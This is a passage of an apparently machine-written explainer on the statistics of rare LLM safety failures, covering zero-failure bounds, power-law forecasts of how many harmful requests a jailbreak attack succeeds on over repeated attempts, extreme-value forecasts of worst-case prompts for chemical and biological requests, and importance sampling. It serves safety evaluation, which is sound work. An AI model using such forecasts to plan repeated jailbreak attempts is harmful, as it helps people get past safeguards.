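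Another way to measure a prompt's risk is to count the samples until its first unsafe answer, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes. The average count can be misleading, because a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time takes 1,000 samples on average to fail but has a 5% chance of failing within the first 51. The method therefore predicts a lower bound on the count for each new prompt.

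### What zero failures prove

If the true failure rate is p, then N independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit for any confidence level and use it to plan small medical trials. For instance, if none of seven patients given a protective treatment loses their hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the true rate of hearing loss is below 31%, the rate they expected without the treatment. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends 3/N for studies of more than 30 patients, but warns that zero recorded events don't prove a treatment harmless and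 advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

Suppose a model passes all 10 samples on each of 1,000 prompts. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent would give an upper limit of 0.03%. But answers to the same prompt share a failure rate, so they provide less evidence about other prompts. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the usual correction gives

effective samples = 10,000/(1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 2,700

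and the limit rises to 0.11%. This correction is slightly cautious. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.3 makes them easiest to miss if every prompt that can fail does so 30% of the time. Even then, the 10,000 passes are worth about 3,200 independent samples.

A table with no failures contains no information about the correlation, so the evaluator has to estimate it from earlier models or similar tests. Alternatively, the evaluator can count prompts instead of answers. The first answers to the 1,000 prompts are independent whatever the correlation, so a limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, is always valid. If the target is the mean rate on these particular prompts, no correction is necessary and the limit is 0.03%. This limit holds because, for a given mean, 10,000 passes are most likely when all the prompts have the same rate, which is the case the formula assumes.

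These limits apply to a single attempt. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a bound for more attempts than the evaluator made. In this test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of prompts would produce no failures in 10 attempts. The share that would produce none in 1,000 attempts is then at least 0.997^100, or 74%. A perfect score on 10,000 answers is therefore compatible with 26% of prompts failing within 1,000 attempts.

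*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates start near zero with few samples and rise as more are drawn, and concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk. Such tests do underestimate the share of prompts with at least one failure, but their estimate of the average failure rate is unbiased even with one sample per prompt. When failures are rare, most small tests find none, but a few overestimate the rate by enough to balance this out on average.

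*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* suggests sampling each prompt until its estimate settles, typically after 20 to 50 samples. However, a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing 50 samples in a row, in which case its estimated failure rate would settle at zero.

### The power law behind extrapolation

Predicting failures over thousands of attempts from a few samples requires an assumption about the prompts that rarely fail. With a beta distribution, the share of prompts that survive m attempts has an exact formula:

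survivors = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + m)/Γ(α + β + m)] ≈ C × m^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function and C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). The first expression is the beta-binomial probability of no failures in m samples. The approximation holds for large m because the last ratio approaches m^(−α).

The power law arises because the prompts with no failures in m attempts are mostly those with failure rates below about 1/m. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to p^(α − 1), so the share of prompts with rates below 1/m is proportional to (1/m)^α. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the share of prompts with no failures by 10^(−α), which is 0.79 for model B.

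For any single prompt, the chance that no attempt has succeeded falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how these exponential curves can average out to a power law. As attempts accumulate, prompts with higher success rates drop out, and the average depends increasingly on those with very low rates. The paper proves that the average follows a power law if the density of success rates near zero also follows one, and under mild conditions only if it does. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail, because every harmful request succeeded within the sampling budget, and the number of requests with no success yet fell faster than any power law.

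Feng and colleagues used the beta power law to forecast how many of 159 harmful requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts at each. They tested 12 combinations of attack method, model and grader, and ran 10,000 attempts per request to find the true answers. Their preferred formula starts from the survivors after k attempts:

survivors after m attempts = survivors after k attempts × (k/m)^α

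The abstract gives a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, while the introduction gives 1.25. The 12 errors in the detailed results average 1.66, so 1.25 is probably a mistake. The plug-in method had an error of 12.04 points. It is a weak baseline because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

An error of a few percentage points can be large relative to the share of requests that survive. In the worst case, the forecast survival rate after 1,000 attempts was 17.5%, but the actual rate was 11.4%. Feng and colleagues note that their forecasts understate the risk more often than they overstate it. The beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations.

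Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a beta-binomial model, but they spend more of the sampling budget on prompts with few successes. They tested this method on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, using data with 10,000 attempts per prompt. It predicted success rates more accurately than fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. The straight-line fit sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

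They also describe a more general danger. Suppose the share of survivors is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. A curve fitted to the early data will follow the large one, which dominates there, but the small one determines what happens after many attempts. They acknowledge that their own method's prediction may also be wrong, even with unlimited samples, because the true rates may not follow a beta distribution.

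### Extrapolating from the 1,000-prompt example

The 1,000-prompt example shows how wrong an extrapolation can be. The table compares the true failures in the example with those under two alternatives from the section on distributions, the beta distribution fitted to four samples per prompt and the population that produces exactly the same four-sample counts. In the example, 80% of prompts never fail, but under both alternatives every prompt eventually fails.

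| Attempts per prompt | True share that fail at least once | Fitted beta | Population with identical counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 100 | 20% | 29% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 41% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 51% | 100% |

The three columns agree up to 10 attempts, more than twice as many as the evaluator made, then diverge. A standard goodness-of-fit test would need about 10,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of rejecting the beta distribution. Even after rejecting it, the evaluator wouldn't know the right forecast, because no number of prompts with four samples each can distinguish the first column from the last.

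In an appendix, Feng and colleagues suggest adding a parameter for the share of prompts that never fail, so that the predicted failures level off below 100%. But four samples per prompt can't determine that share.

Singh and Singh calculate the full range of forecasts compatible with a given set of counts. In this example, the first and last columns are the extremes of that range, so with four samples per prompt, the forecast for 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%.

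They also applied the method to mathematics and programming problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each, where the rare event is a success. With 16 samples per problem and no limit on the number of problems, the highest and lowest possible shares of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts differed by a factor of 1.5 in one case and more than 2,600 in another. With 64 samples per problem, the gap shrank to about 3% for two models on the MATH benchmark and almost disappeared for one on GSM8K. This may explain why Feng and colleagues did well with 100 samples per request, since they extrapolated only tenfold.

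Taking more samples per prompt is therefore more useful here than beta-distribution theory suggests. In a simulation with 10,000 samples in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 samples on each of 1,000 prompts. That split is a good choice if the rates follow a beta distribution, because prompts with moderate rates then help to determine how many have tiny ones. Without that assumption, prompts with moderate rates provide little information about the tiny rates. With 300 samples per prompt, the three populations in the table would show failures on 20%, 35% and 95% of prompts, so an evaluator could easily tell them apart.

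Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from repeated trapping, since some animals may be almost impossible to catch. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) proposes counting only the animals whose chance of capture exceeds a threshold. An AI evaluator could likewise estimate the share of prompts that fail more than, say, 1% of the time, instead of the share that can fail at all. The threshold can depend on how often people are expected to try each prompt. If nobody is likely to try a prompt more than 100 times, a failure rate below 0.01% means less than a 1% chance of failure on that prompt.

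### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The beta power law describes repeated attempts at the same prompts, so it depends on the lowest failure rates. A developer may instead worry that a million users will find a prompt much worse than any in the test. That risk depends on the highest failure rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts these rates by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a small test.

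The method converts each prompt's failure rate p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the score of the worst prompt in n rises in a straight line with log n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically fails 1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 10% of the time. Going from 1% to 10% halves −log p, and if the line continues, every further tenfold increase in prompts will halve it again. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then fail 32% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 would fail 56% of the time.

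Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, generating 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

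In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular harmful reply directly from the model, which let them measure rates far too small to find by sampling. But a model can give harmful information in many other words, so these probabilities understate the real risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's rate would exceed 50%.

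Using only ten prompts makes the forecasts sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but real attackers learn from what works. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from a thousand test prompts to a billion user requests would require a millionfold extrapolation.

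### Measuring very low failure rates with fewer samples

Even an average takes many samples to measure when failures are very rare. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 (99.999%, or "five-nines", reliability) with a standard error a tenth of that rate, an evaluator needs about 10 million independent samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by sampling more often where the model tends to fail.

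They used nine templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Their method starts by sampling the versions uniformly and recording which names and numbers appear in the failures. Over ten rounds, it samples those values more and more often. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each failure:

estimated failure rate = average of (failure × P/Q)

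where P is the version's probability under uniform sampling and Q is its probability under the new scheme. If a version is 50 times as likely to appear as before, each failure on it counts as 1/50. The estimate is unbiased as long as every version that can fail still has some chance of selection, so Kim and colleagues always draw a fraction of the samples uniformly.

The method needed up to 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The largest gain came from one model on one template, and most gains were between 1 and 20 times. Kim and colleagues also chose the best settings after seeing the results, which an evaluator working on a new model couldn't do.

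The reduction in samples depends on how concentrated the failures are. Suppose the overall rate is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator knows that 80% of failures come from a particular 1% of versions. The best possible split of samples between the two groups reduces the number needed by a factor of only 3.5, because the other 20% of failures are still hard to find. If 99.9% of failures came from that 1%, the factor would be 58. On one template, the same number appeared in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures, and the factor was between 2.4 and 5.4.

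The sampling scheme assumes that the evaluator can list every possible prompt and knows how likely each is in use. That is realistic for a template but not for open-ended conversation. The scheme also adjusts each name or number separately, so it may miss failures that occur only when two particular values appear together. It can't start until uniform sampling has found at least one failure.

Kim and colleagues scored a majority vote of 4 to 24 answers to each problem, which removes occasional random mistakes and leaves the consistent ones. Their results therefore describe a system that takes votes, and the savings were smaller when each vote used fewer answers. They count each vote as one inference, so a vote of 16 answers takes 16 times as many inferences as they report. This doesn't change the savings relative to uniform sampling, because uniform sampling would need the same votes.

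On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time with 16 votes and gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time. An ordinary test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly miss this difference. When a model had no failures in a million samples, Kim and colleagues instead reported the zero-failure bound, which is 5.3 failures per million at their 99% confidence level.
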